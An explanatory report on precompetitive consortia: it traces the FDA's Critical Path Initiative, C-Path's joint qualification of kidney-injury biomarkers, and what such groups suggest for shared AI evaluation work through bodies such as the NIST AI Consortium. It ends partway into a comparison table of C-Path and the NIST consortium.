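# Precompetitive Consortia for Shared Evaluation Science in Medicine and AI

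## What precompetitive consortia are and why drug regulators wanted them

A precompetitive consortium is a group of competitors, usually joined by public bodies, that builds knowledge or tools all its members can use while still competing on products. Drug companies have worked in dozens of these groups over the past twenty years, mostly on better ways to measure whether a drug is safe and effective. Companies that build advanced AI systems have recently formed their own groups, which also work on measurement. The drug groups have the longer record, and a regulator's complaint did much to shape them.

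The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine may be sold in the United States, described a "pipeline problem" in *Innovation or Stagnation* (2004). Governments and companies were spending more on biomedical research, and scientists had sequenced the human genome, yet from 2000 onward fewer new drugs reached regulators worldwide. The FDA quoted estimates that bringing one new medicine to market cost between $0.8 billion and $1.7 billion, and that the investment behind a launch had risen 55 percent in five years. A compound entering Phase 1, the first round of human testing, had about an 8 percent chance of reaching the market, down from a historical rate of about 14 percent.

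The agency took the cost range from a research centre at Tufts University and a trade journal article, and the success rates from the same article. Success rates differ somewhat between samples, but roughly nine candidates in ten failed overall. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Workshop Summary* of a February 2010 meeting, John Wagner of the drug company Merck cited an average success rate of about 11 percent for ten large companies between 1991 and 2000, and 5 percent for cancer drugs.

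The FDA blamed the methods used to evaluate drugs. Discovery science had advanced quickly, but companies still tested the results with "the tools of the last century." Animal toxicology had changed little in decades, and large trials were expensive gambles, so companies learned of problems late. One company estimated that liver toxicity alone, in drugs that had already reached human trials, had cost it more than $2 billion over ten years. The agency also cited a consultancy's estimate that a 10 percent improvement in predicting failures before clinical trials could save $100 million per drug.

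The FDA had already seen better measures speed up the development of HIV drugs. It agreed to judge the drugs by patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, and later by the amount of virus in the blood. Some drugs then went from first human use to market in as little as three and a half years. To settle on these measures, the agency brought together the organisations that held the data and analysed it with industry and academic researchers.

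Not everyone accepted the FDA's diagnosis. *The FDA Critical Path Initiative and Its Influence on New Drug Development* (Woodcock and Woosley, 2008) lists the rival explanations: genomics was too young to support drug development, companies had made poor business decisions, or regulators asked for too much. The 2004 report offers no way to tell how much each of these contributed. The FDA also had reason to prefer its own explanation, because critics were saying both that its requirements stifled innovation and that its standards were too low. Woodcock and Woosley openly present better testing science as the way to satisfy both camps. The agency refused to lower safety standards. It argued that imprecise tests leave regulators uncertain and therefore more cautious, so more precise tests would help companies without putting patients at risk. The HIV case is good evidence that a better measure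 can speed development, but the report does not establish the much larger claim that poor measures caused the slump.

### Why no single company fixes the tools

The FDA's explanation for why nobody was building better tests, despite their value, was that "no one is charged" with the job, in the words of Woodcock and Woosley. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, paid for discovery, so universities focused on that. Companies worked on their own products, and the FDA had neither the mandate nor the budget to develop the tests itself.

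The companies stood to gain most, but one that developed a better test alone would bear the whole cost, whether it shared the test or not. For example, drug developers watch for kidney damage with two blood tests, creatinine and urea nitrogen, which were 105 years old by 2010 and cannot detect subtle injury from drugs, according to Woosley in *Why Medical Product Development Has Special Requirements* (2010). A company that finds a protein in urine that rises earlier has to pay for the studies that tie the protein to real damage. It can then keep the finding to itself and use it in its own trials. Under this traditional route, as *Exclusive Drug Labeling Rights as a New Incentive* (2021) points out, the measure stays effectively private to one company and one trial. The company may also have to defend the measure again in every application. Alternatively, it can prove the measure to general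 satisfaction and let everyone use it, which gives its rivals a better test for free.

Companies improved their methods, but Janet Woodcock, then the FDA's deputy commissioner for operations, told Applied Clinical Trials in *Critical Path Initiative* (2005) that they often did not share what they learned. She also said the lessons did not generalise because they were "always tied to specific projects".

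A company willing to bear the cost would still have too little data. Before researchers can trust the urine protein, they have to see it rise with many compounds that harm kidneys and stay flat with many that do not, preferably in more than one laboratory. No single company has tested enough compounds of either kind. Mark McClellan, then at the Brookings Institution, said at the 2010 workshop that the Institute of Medicine summarised that combining datasets could supply enough evidence to validate measures and disease models that no participant could validate alone.

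In digital mammography, the FDA had already encountered a study too large for any one company to run. Manufacturers believed that digital images would detect breast cancer more accurately than film, but showing this would take 40,000 patients. The FDA proposed that four companies each study 10,000 patients under a common protocol. The National Cancer Institute agreed to conduct the trial and shared the cost with the companies. The pooled results could test whether digital was more accurate than film, and each manufacturer could still use the results for its own machine.

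The most useful data were often the hardest to get. Researchers testing a measure of kidney injury need data on drugs that failed because they injured the kidneys, but companies seldom publish the details of failures. The FDA saw every company's failures but could not disclose them. Woodcock and Woosley wrote that the agency held the world's largest collection of animal test data with matching results from human trials, but that most of it was usable in its existing form only as a record of individual drug programmes.

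A safety test is useful to a company when regulators trust it, and they have more reason to trust a test that many laboratories have tried. Some companies might still prefer to own a better test and keep the advantage. But Joseph Menetski, of the Biomarkers Consortium at the Foundation for the NIH, told Diagnostics World News (2019) that handing off this work lets companies "just focus on the drug". "Companies just want a good tool," he said, "and if it's somebody else's tool so be it."

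American semiconductor manufacturers had reasoned the same way before drug makers did. They were losing their market to Japan, and in 1987 they set up a joint research body called SEMATECH, with matching money from the Defense Department. Members could patent inventions from the joint work only if they licensed them to the other members free of charge. The United States had regained market leadership by 1994, though the timing alone does not show that SEMATECH was the cause. William Spencer, SEMATECH's chair emeritus, told the Institute of Medicine workshop that the project had needed a crisis and leadership from within the industry to get started, and by 2004 the drug industry had a crisis of its own.

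### From the FDA's report to an institute in Tucson

The FDA used the phrase "critical path" for the steps between identifying a candidate drug and winning approval to sell it. Its Critical Path Initiative, launched with the 2004 report, aimed to improve the science of those steps. More than 100 groups sent comments, and in 2006 the agency published a list of 76 projects that it thought would help. Its top priority was new biomarkers, which are measurable biological signs of health, disease or injury. The agency had little money to offer. Three years after the launch, Woodcock wrote for the FDA that the initiative had so far relied on existing budgets and the efforts of staff and partners.

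The University of Arizona, where the physician and pharmacologist Raymond Woosley was a senior administrator, was the first university to respond. Woosley already had a similar idea, which Kirkpatrick's *Critical Path Institute* traces to notes he and a few friends made over dinner in Tucson in late summer 2003, some months before the FDA's report came out. In early 2004 the FDA, the university and the research organisation SRI International agreed to create a non-profit devoted to the initiative. Woosley founded it as the Critical Path Institute, or C-Path. It incorporated in January 2005 and began work that July.

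C-Path's early core funding came from Arizona rather than from drug companies, so that FDA scientists could take part without a conflict of interest. Woodcock and Woosley report a five-year commitment of $10 million from Tucson, Pima County, neighbouring municipalities and private foundations, while Kirkpatrick, writing for C-Path's twentieth anniversary, says that donors helped raise $5 million. The $10 million figure is probably more reliable because it comes from the institute's president, writing closer to the events.

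Woosley signed the FDA's *MOU 225-05-8000*, a memorandum of understanding with C-Path, on 14 September 2005, and Woodcock signed on 17 October. The two sides agreed to foster "new evaluation tools to inform medical product development", and the memorandum calls C-Path a "neutral ground" where universities, companies and government could test ideas. It created no enforceable obligations. Each side paid its own costs of attending meetings, and either could leave on 30 days' notice. C-Path gained the regulator's participation, which was worth more than a binding contract with anyone else to a company unsure whether the FDA would ever accept a new test in an application.

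In March 2006 C-Path announced its first consortium, the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium. Eight drug companies joined at the start, and the number soon reached fifteen. They shared their methods and data for detecting cancer risk and damage to the kidneys, liver and blood vessels. When a method looked promising at one company, a second company would repeat the experiments behind it. More than 160 scientists took part, including 25 from the FDA and its European counterpart who served as advisers.

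The consortium model spread, and the FDA's *Scientific Public Private Partnerships and Consortia* lists some sixty groups in which staff from its drug centre participate. The underlying need also remains, and Duke-Margolis' *Preliminary Policy Roadmap Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review* (2026), a draft from a health policy institute at Duke University, is still based on the premise that better use of biomarkers requires shared action by the FDA, companies, consortia and others.

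### What the terms mean

*The Precompetitive Space for Drug or Vaccine Development* (Barrett, 2023) defines *precompetitive* work as solving a problem that competing companies share, when the solution would give none of them a competitive advantage. For instance, a urine test for kidney damage is precompetitive, but the new drug that a company checks with it is not. Barrett concedes that the boundary is hard to draw and that companies draw it in different places.

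A *drug development tool* is a method, material or measure that can help develop and judge drugs. The FDA's *Drug Development Tool (DDT) Qualification Programs* covers animal models and questionnaires as well as laboratory tests, so a numeric scale on which patients rate their pain counts as a tool.

One kind of tool is the *biomarker*, which the FDA's *DDT Glossary* defines as a characteristic that researchers measure as an indicator of normal biology, disease, or the body's response to something such as a treatment. An example is a urine protein that rises when a drug injures the kidneys. How a patient feels, functions or survives is not a biomarker.

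A tool's *context of use* states the purpose, population and conditions for which it is meant to be valid. Woodcock and Woosley give the example of a genetic test that identifies patients with one subtype of a disease so that a trial can enrol them. Evidence that would support that use might be far too weak to justify using the same test as proof that a drug works.

*Qualification* is the regulator's formal conclusion that people can rely on a tool within its context of use. Woosley recounts that American and European regulators made their first joint qualification decision on 7 April 2008, for kidney biomarkers, based on data that C-Path's consortium had submitted the previous June. That decision concerned preclinical tests, which are done before a drug reaches people. The FDA did not qualify a biomarker of acute kidney injury for clinical trials until late 2018, according to Diagnostics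 World News.

Once the FDA has qualified a tool, any company can use it in any drug programme that fits the qualified use, generally without the agency reconsidering whether it is suitable. Qualification is voluntary, and a company may still argue for a measure in its own application. The FDA notes that the owner keeps its intellectual property, but anyone who requests qualification agrees to make the tool publicly available for the stated use. The agency acknowledges that qualifying a tool often takes more resources than a single organisation has, and it encourages applicants to form groups.

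### The same problem in AI

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a version of the shared-tool problem. Each builds its own evaluations, which are procedures for measuring what a system can do or how it behaves, including the tasks, settings and grading. A developer might test whether a model gives useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, then cite a low score as evidence that the model is safe to release. Few of these evaluations have been validated across firms, which would require a second developer to run the same procedure on its own models and check that the scores mean the same thing. Governments, customers and outside researchers still have to rely on the results to judge safety claims.

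AI developers face broadly the same obstacles that held back drug companies. A good evaluation takes expert time and computing power to build, and once it is public, the builder's rivals can use it too. A developer that can try the evaluation only on its own models will also struggle to tell whether a low score means the model is safe or the test is weak. The reward for sharing is less certain for AI developers, since drug companies wanted shared tools largely because the FDA would accept the results.

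AI companies can already meet through several organizations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, hosts the NIST AI Consortium, a research group that began as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and took its present name in May 2026. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and researchers, builds shared benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by frontier AI developers, works on safety practices and helps those developers share safety information.

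## Choosing a problem that competitors can work on together

A consortium must first choose a problem its members can work on together. Competitors will not pool work on the products they sell or lend staff to a project that none of them needs. The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, C-Path's first, began by studying several kinds of drug injury at the same time. Its kidney work was the first to persuade regulators, whose published reviews describe it in detail.

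### Why the kidney suited drug companies

The standard blood tests for kidney function measure creatinine and urea nitrogen, wastes that healthy kidneys clear. Both rise late in kidney damage, and creatinine can look fairly normal until an animal has lost about half of its nephrons, the kidney's filtering units, according to *Specific effects on kidneys relevant for performing a dietary cumulative risk assessment*, a report on pesticide residues. The tests also give false alarms, because severe dehydration or muscle loss can change the readings even when the kidneys are healthy.

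Late warning of kidney damage makes human trials harder to run. If a drug harms animals' kidneys, the company usually keeps volunteers' doses well below the harmful level. The FDA's *Qualification Decision and Executive Summary* notes that this limit can stop a company from testing doses high enough to work.

*Immunoaffinity proteomics for kidney injury biomarkers in male beagle dogs* cites figures showing that about a third of drug candidates fail on safety and that kidney injury accounts for 9 percent of those failures. At those rates, kidney injury ends the development of roughly 3 candidates in 100, so a large company would encounter the problem repeatedly.

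Companies had already developed newer safety tests that might replace the old ones, but methods differed from company to company and nobody had validated the tests independently, so regulators could not tell which to prefer, according to C-Path's *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*. Merck had studied a urine protein called trefoil factor 3 extensively. Novartis had kidney safety data from a two-year research agreement with the FDA, PharmaTimes' *EMEA, FDA jointly qualify renal biomarkers* reported. Because the old tests were weak and there were several candidates to replace them, kidney markers were the "logical test case" for the FDA's new qualification process, in the words of *Proteomic Candidate Biomarkers of Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity in the Rat*.

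### From in-house tests to a joint submission

Under the launch plan, C-Path would pass the results of the members' cross-checks to the FDA. Members would see the data on test methods and could license any resulting patentable technology. In Pharmaceutical Executive in 2006, the journalist Jill Wechsler warned that such projects could collapse if members did not do their share or fought over intellectual property. This one grew, and had seventeen member companies by 2010, when Nature Biotechnology devoted a special issue to the work.

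The kidney group considered 22 candidate markers and put forward seven, because it had too little data on many of the others. *Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity* (Blank, De Felice and colleagues, 2009) gives the FDA reviewers' account of what followed. To test a marker, a laboratory dosed rats with a substance known to poison the kidneys, collected their urine, and compared the marker's level with the damage visible in kidney tissue under a microscope. The submission drew on 43 short studies: 19 from Novartis, 20 from Merck and 4 from the FDA's own laboratory, according to *Final conclusions on the pilot Joint EMEA/FDA VXDS experience* (2009), which gives the verdict of the European Medicines Agency (EMA).

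The companies cross-checked each other's work less than the launch plan suggested. Merck supplied the data on albumin and trefoil factor 3, and Novartis supplied the data on clusterin, cystatin C, β2-microglobulin and total protein. Kidney injury molecule-1 (KIM-1), which damaged kidney cells release into urine, was the only new marker that all three laboratories measured. The cancer drug cisplatin and the antibiotic gentamicin were the only poisons that all three gave to rats. Merck and Novartis never tested portions of the same urine sample to see whether their KIM-1 readings agreed.

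The KIM-1 results from the three laboratories matched closely, even though Novartis used a different strain of rat. The cut-off that would wrongly flag about 5 percent of undamaged rats was a 1.87-fold rise at Novartis, 1.88-fold at Merck and 1.77-fold at the FDA.

The consortium filed its first package in June 2007 and added eight supplements by late November, many of them answering reviewers' questions. Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA, EMA to Consider Additional Drug Safety Test Results* (2008) reported that this was the first time a group of drug companies had jointly proposed new safety tests to both regulators.

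### How accurate the markers were

The reviewers compared tests by a statistic called the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen rat with visible kidney damage has a higher reading than a randomly chosen rat without it. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The EMA gives these figures for Novartis's rats, with separate results for the glomeruli, which filter the blood, and the tubules, which recover useful substances from the filtered fluid.

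| Test | Tubule damage (135 injured rats) | Glomerulus damage (41 injured rats) |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine (standard) | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Urea nitrogen (standard) | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| KIM-1 | 0.89 | – |
| Clusterin | 0.85 | – |
| Cystatin C | – | 0.90 |
| β2-microglobulin | – | 0.89 |
| Total protein | – | 0.86 |

With so few cases of glomerulus damage, total protein's advantage over urea nitrogen was not statistically significant. In Merck's rats, KIM-1 and albumin outperformed both blood tests. Trefoil factor 3 did not, but it added information when Merck combined it with those tests.

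The companies and the FDA disagreed about how to count poisoned rats whose tissue looked normal. The consortium preferred to leave them out, arguing that a high marker reading might reflect damage that was too early to see or in a part of the kidney that nobody had examined. Blank and colleagues counted high readings in these rats as false alarms, since no one had shown that damage followed. The figures in the table use this stricter count.

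The microscope readings used as the standard of truth were a bigger weakness. Pathologists examined one slice of one kidney per rat, and most knew which dose the rat had received. The FDA team proposed that Merck and Novartis exchange slides and grade each other's. Instead, the consortium sent 256 slides to a pathologist at SRI International, which had helped to create C-Path. In 42 percent of the Novartis cases, this pathologist disagreed with the company about whether the rat was injured. Even by the consortium's more lenient count, KIM-1's score on those rats fell from 0.95 to 0.82, though it stayed well above creatinine's 0.62. On the Merck slides, albumin no longer outperformed the blood tests. KIM-1 has by far the best support of the seven because it held up in three laboratories and under a second pathologist.

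Both regulators nonetheless accepted all seven markers in 2008, but only as an optional addition to the standard tests for acute kidney injury in rats. The markers cannot replace examining kidney tissue under a microscope, and the consortium had too little data to show that they track a kidney's recovery. The FDA's reviewers also thought the evidence on false alarms was limited. For KIM-1, it came from only two substances that do not harm the kidney. Accepting the markers was reasonable because companies that use them still run the standard tests, which limits the harm a misleading marker can do.

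### The decision on human use

The markers would be most useful in human trials. Woodcock said in 2008 that human tests might one day allow the approval of more powerful drugs, including some then held back because they damaged the kidneys. C-Path's consortium needed another ten years and a partner, the Biomarkers Consortium, to get the markers to human trials.

In 2018 the FDA qualified a single score that combines six urine markers. Clusterin, cystatin C and KIM-1 came from the rat list, and the other three were NAG, NGAL and osteopontin. For each volunteer, researchers divide each marker's level after dosing by its level before, adjusting for how dilute the urine is. They multiply the six ratios together and take the sixth root:

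CM = (r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄ × r₅ × r₆)^(1/6)

If three markers double and three stay the same, the score is about 1.41. Researchers then average the scores across everyone who received the same dose, again by multiplying and taking a root, and compare the result with a threshold for a group of that size.

The thresholds came from 76 healthy people who took no drug, and no one had checked them on a second dataset. The consortia also submitted data on 39 patients with mesothelioma, a cancer, of whom 35 had received cisplatin and 13 had developed kidney injury. The patients' scores were outside the healthy range even before treatment, so the FDA limited the score to early trials in healthy volunteers. It also required that the drug being tested already be suspected of harming the kidney tubules. The score can show that a dose group looks abnormal, but the FDA did not qualify it for monitoring individuals.

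Companies have since used the panel when choosing doses and deciding whether to continue with a drug, according to C-Path (2026), which cites case studies by authors from Genentech, Merck and C-Path itself. The consortium now wants a wider qualification. The FDA asked for more evidence that the laboratory tests are good enough to guide decisions about individuals in its *Qualification Plan Determination Letter* (2024). C-Path's *BmDR Newsletter March 2026* (2026) said the team planned to file the full application between April and June.

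### What the members kept to themselves

Companies could join without revealing which drugs they were developing. Many of the toxic substances tested were familiar ones, such as cisplatin, gentamicin and mercuric chloride. The FDA review describes how one Merck compound affected rats' kidneys but identifies it only as "carbapenem A", after the family of antibiotics it belongs to. In later work on injury to the pancreas, C-Path lists some of the test substances simply as "proprietary drug candidates".

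This secrecy did little to hinder the project. To judge a marker, a reviewer has to know whether the kidney was damaged and how high the marker rose, but not which disease the company hoped to treat. Members could therefore hide a compound's identity and still give the regulators results for individual animals, which the FDA stored with restricted access. Across all its work on organ injury, the consortium has used more than 90 nonclinical studies and more than ten clinical ones.

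### Four conditions for a suitable problem

The kidney case suggests four conditions that a problem should meet before competitors try to solve it together. The most obvious is that the problem hurts all the competitors. If kidney damage had been a problem only for Merck's drugs, Novartis would have had little reason to contribute 19 studies.

The answer should also give no company much of a product advantage. A company that learns KIM-1 works can drop a harmful compound sooner, but it does not learn what to make instead. By contrast, a test that identifies the patients who respond best to one company's drug would help sell that drug, so the company would want to keep the test to itself. The same reasoning supports pooling records of trial patients who received a placebo, as C-Path later did for Alzheimer's disease, because those records reveal little about the drug being tested.

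A problem suits a consortium better if much of the data already exists but is held by separate companies. Members can then contribute results they have already paid for, and each gets back more than it puts in. The drawback is that data collected for another purpose may not be good enough for the consortium's. Blank and colleagues pointed out that the companies had designed their rat studies to characterise compounds, not markers, and asked for purpose-built studies in future. A consortium can start with old data but may have to pay for new experiments to complete its work.

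Finally, the members should know who will use the answer. The FDA and EMA had laid the groundwork for joint reviews in 2004, before the consortium existed, and during the review they told the companies which evidence was missing. Without the agencies, the members could have argued indefinitely about how much evidence was enough.

These conditions come from one success, so competitors may still be able to work together on a problem that lacks one of them. The conditions are more useful for identifying where an agreement is likely to break down.

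### Sorting AI evaluation materials by commercial sensitivity

AI evaluation as a whole meets some of these conditions. Every frontier developer has to pay for evaluations, and the results are spread across separate companies. But AI evaluation has no user as definite as the FDA, and the risk of giving away a product advantage depends on what the developers share. Most parts of an evaluation have a rough counterpart in the kidney work.

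| What developers could share | Kidney counterpart | Commercial sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Human baselines | Normal readings in healthy rats and people | Low |
| Grading methods | Agreed terms and scale for tissue damage | Low for dangers, higher for paid work |
| Test items | Known poisons given to rats | Low for dangers, higher for paid work |
| Elicitation methods | Procedures for dosing rats and collecting urine | High, but disputed |
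| Unreleased models' results | Results for live drug candidates | Highest |

A human baseline is the score that people achieve on a test also given to a model. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a model that solves 60 percent of a set of biology problems performs like a student or an expert. Recruiting experts is slow and expensive, every developer needs similar baselines, and knowing how biologists score does not help anyone build a better model. Baselines therefore suit joint work about as well as the kidney markers did. Developers might still disagree about whom to recruit and how long to give them, since a weak group of experts makes every model look more capable, and so more dangerous.

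Grading is difficult whenever an answer is more than a number or a multiple-choice letter. One developer may score a vague description of a weapon as harmless while another scores it as dangerous. The kidney companies had agreed on a scale from 0 to 5 for tissue damage, but the SRI pathologist used one from 0 to 4, which made the two sets of grades hard to compare. AI developers could avoid this problem by agreeing on written criteria and worked examples. The commercial objection is that a reliable grader can also be used to train models by rewarding good answers, so sharing criteria for good legal advice or computer code would help a rival. Criteria for recognising dangerous answers are worth much less to a rival, so they are the easier place to start.

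Test items also differ in how much they would reveal to competitors. A bank of realistic accounting or programming tasks could help a rival train its models, and might also show which customers a developer is after. Questions about dangerous knowledge reveal less, but developers can't share them as freely as toxicologists use gentamicin. That drug damages a rat's kidneys even when its effects are widely known, whereas an AI test loses its value if its questions end up in training data. Some questions are also too hazardous to publish. These are good reasons to control who sees the questions, but they aren't commercial reasons to withhold them from a consortium.

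Elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and computing effort used to draw out what a model can do, is the hardest to classify as competitive or precompetitive. A developer that does it badly may decide that a model is safe when a determined user could get far more out of it, which is a strong reason to share the best methods. But these methods can also improve the product. Tools and instructions that help a model finish a long hacking exercise may well help it finish a long programming job for a customer. The drug companies in the kidney consortium did not face this problem, because a better way to collect urine from rats did not improve their drugs.

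Elicitation methods are more commercially sensitive for a developer that thinks it is ahead. A developer that regards its methods as ordinary engineering loses little by sharing them, but one that believes they give it an edge will refuse. Developers could compromise by disclosing how many attempts and what kinds of tools they gave a model, and how much computing power they used, while keeping the exact instructions private. Outsiders could then judge whether a low score is informative, although they could not reproduce it.

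Results for unreleased models are the most sensitive because they show how good a competitor's next product will be. Removing the name, as Merck did with its carbapenem, would protect an AI developer much less. There are so few frontier developers that rivals could often guess whose model it was, and the score is what they would most like to know. A developer might still want to warn the others about a dangerous ability that their own models could soon acquire. The companies would need a way to pass on such warnings, which they can set up without pooling their scores.

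## Setting up a neutral host and membership terms

Once competitors have agreed on a problem, the founders have to decide who will host the group, who will pay and who may join. Members will also want to know who owns the results, what they may publish and who can see the raw data they contribute. If a regulator takes part, the founders must decide whether it votes or only advises. C-Path and NIST answered most of these questions differently from each other.

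### A host with no drugs to sell

C-Path makes no medicines, so a company can send it the records of a failed compound without giving them to a competitor. It is also separate from the FDA. If the agency had hosted the kidney work, it would have had to judge markers developed in its own project.

C-Path started with six full-time employees, according to its *Annual Report 2016* (2016). By 2024 it listed projects on more than two dozen conditions, from asthma to tuberculosis. A new consortium can therefore use C-Path's existing contracts and databases.

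Some of these groups are small. According to C-Path's *Data Collaboration Center*, four academic medical centres and three drug companies joined the one for polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition in which cysts fill the kidneys. A patients' foundation and private donors funded the group. C-Path says its imaging biomarker contributed to the approval of the first drug to slow the disease, though the size of that contribution is hard to measure.

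### Who pays

C-Path at first relied on Arizona donors for its core costs, and government money later began to shrink. Citeline's *Critical Path Institute's New Business Model* reported that Woosley's successor, Carolyn Compton, rewrote the funding rules within six months of arriving so that fees from large drug companies could pay for overheads.

That change made C-Path more dependent on the companies whose tools it submits to regulators. The FDA's money creates a different conflict, because the agency helps pay for applications that it then judges. C-Path has some protection because neither side supplies all its income. The FDA and its parent department account for 43 percent of funding, or $20.7 million, according to C-Path's *FDA Acknowledgement* (2025), which uses the institute's audit for fiscal 2025. Non-government sources account for the other 57 percent, or $27.3 million, but C-Path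 does not separate company fees from charitable grants in that figure.

The FDA's share of C-Path's income has fallen, although the amount has not. In its 2024 slides, C-Path reported $19.4 million from the government, then 54 percent of a smaller total. In the newer figures, government money is about 7 percent higher and other income 67 percent higher. If C-Path's financial year still starts in July, as it did in 2005, the newer figures end in mid-2025 and would not include any later cut.

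The institute's agreement with the FDA was worth $97.8 million from 2014 to 2024, according to the contracts database HigherGov. The federal grant record in AI Analytics' *Critical Path Public Private Partnerships* shows $13.4 million for fiscal 2024 and an end date of August 2029, though that date does not guarantee any yearly amount.

Other medical consortia publish their dues. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI) charges companies $5,500 to $77,000 a year, depending on their sales. The Pistoia Alliance, which helps life-science companies work together, lists a range of $8,400 to $63,000 in *Become a member*. Dues on that scale can keep an office open but do not produce data, so a company that contributes nothing else leaves the main work to the other members.

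### Who owns and sees the data

C-Path has published detailed terms for its Rare Disease Cures Accelerator-Data and Analytics Platform, which holds patient records from many organisations. Each contributor signs its own agreement and keeps ownership of its data.

The contributor also decides how widely to share. It can exclude certain kinds of researcher, perhaps because the patients never consented to share with them, or require its own approval for each request. C-Path (2020) records these terms separately for every dataset. The contributor can also replace patients' names with codes and destroy the key. At the strictest setting, outsiders can search a description of the dataset and read earlier analyses, but cannot see individual patients' records.

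Researchers who want the records themselves must apply, stating how they will use the data, who will see it and what they plan to publish. After approval, they sign a contract. Under C-Path's *Data Use Agreement* (2022), contractors may see the data only if the research plan names them and they accept terms at least as strict as the agreement's. Every user needs a separate login.

According to conference slides from the Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI, 2017), C-Path's users at the time promised to report any misuse and to credit the source in publications. They also promised not to try to identify patients or patent anything that came out of the data.

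The patent rule matters most to competitors. A company keeps its own records, but nobody can use a rival's records to patent a measure the whole industry needs. The rule was looser in C-Path's first consortium, whose launch plan allowed for patents and let members license them.

Frontier developers could use graded access in much the same way. A developer might give every member access to its human baselines but only a description of its test questions.

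### Regulators as advisers

C-Path invites regulators to comment at every stage, and an FDA representative advised the polycystic kidney disease group. In the earlier kidney project, the agencies also advised, and the companies decided what to file. If FDA staff had voted on that decision, the agency would have found it awkward to reject the application later.

The advice is not binding, so a consortium can follow it for years and still get a refusal. Companies accept that risk because even informal advice is valuable when it comes from someone at the agency that will make the decision.

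### The NIST AI Consortium

NIST chose to host its consortium itself. In the founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2 November 2023), it invited any organisation that could contribute expertise, products, data or models. It planned nine kinds of work, including benchmarks for potentially harmful capabilities, test environments, and guidance on red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. NIST meant the consortium to help carry out the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed three days before the notice.

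NIST received more than 600 letters of interest in 75 days, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*. More than 200 organisations had joined the consortium by 8 February 2024. NIST's first membership list includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also includes Bank of America, the New York Public Library, the technology office of the State of Kansas and the seed company Beck's Superior Hybrids. MLCommons and the Frontier Model Forum joined as members in their own right.

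Every member signs a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, or CRADA, a standard contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and outside organisations. US law lets the laboratory contribute staff, equipment and premises under a CRADA, but not money. NIST sets out the intellectual property terms in the CRADA template, which it gives to applicants who qualify, so outsiders cannot readily compare its ownership rules with C-Path's.

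NIST said it expected members to contribute technical expertise, models, data or products, and support such as meeting space. It set no minimum contribution and did not require members to share any particular dataset.

The members divided into five working groups covering risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. White, Malaika and colleagues, writing for the Linux Foundation's AI and data arm, reported that people from its community had joined all five.

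The consortium first met in person on 7 December 2024, at the University of Maryland, when it had more than 290 members. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, members presented three main pieces of work:

- findings on a template that organisations could use to report voluntarily how they manage the risks of generative AI
- ways to improve tests of whether a model helps people misuse chemistry or biology, covering what the model can do, who might misuse it and how to run the test
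- an assessment of safeguards against deliberate misuse, including for models that companies offer as an online service

None of these findings and proposals was a finished evaluation that two developers could run and compare. Ten months was perhaps too soon to expect one, since the kidney group took fifteen months to file its first package. But the consortium showed little public activity after that. NIST had expected to take new applications in 2025, but it was still refusing them when it updated its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) that June.

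FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the May 2026 renaming as the first news of the group in some time. FedScoop also said that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. This is slightly overstated, because NIST had published a summary of the Maryland meeting, but that summary was too short for outsiders to judge the working groups' progress.

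### A new name and wider aims

On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium. The goal in the founding notice had been "safe and trustworthy" AI. NIST (2026) instead described a measurement science to promote the development and use of AI, and based the work on an executive order from President Trump and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST said the group would continue some of its earlier work but also support AI-enabled science and promote the use of American AI technology.

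NIST also replaced the five working groups with six task groups. The first writes "zero drafts", early versions of testing standards that then enter the private sector's standard-setting process. The second develops tools for ARIA, NIST's programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, and the third identifies gaps and open questions in evaluation science. The fourth works with IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, on language-model problems such as false information, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning, so that intelligence analysts can rely on the models. The fifth writes templates for documenting datasets, models and tests.

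The sixth is the chemical and biological security group, which NIST is restarting from the old consortium. Its subject is the most like the kidney problem, since every frontier developer faces it and none is likely to win customers by having the best test. However, NIST asks this group to "share insights" on measurement, which is much less than sharing results.

The terms of entry have become more formal. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* (July 2026), foreign organisations may apply but individuals may not, and NIST screens every applicant. Each member's contract must name everyone who contributes, even informally, and a new colleague cannot start until NIST has returned a signed amendment. Existing members must also sign an amendment accepting the new aims.

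That amendment limits what members may say publicly about the consortium to one approved statement. In that statement, members say that they are collaborating with NIST on a new measurement science, and that NIST neither evaluates commercial products through the consortium nor endorses them. Members may repost NIST's own announcements, but they must send opinion articles to NIST for clearance.

A government agency has good reason to stop companies from advertising their membership as an official seal of approval, but the rule also stops members from describing what their task groups do. NIST gives the full list of activities only to members, so outsiders have to rely on what the agency chooses to publish. In 2023 NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". In October 2026 its page on joining the consortium still had that sentence, but without the phrase "open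 and transparent".

In May 2026 NIST described the consortium's research as ongoing, but in July it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August. The clearest public sign of activity since then is NIST's 20 October update to its joining page, which now invites members to help build a measurement science for "super intelligence". Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, an article on the new Super Intelligence Force, that the White House had already adopted the term. NIST's list of the expertise it wants no longer includes safety, fairness or red-teaming. It still includes testing methods and now also lists security vulnerabilities.

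### Broad membership or a small group

| | C-Path | NIST AI Consortium |
|---|---|---|
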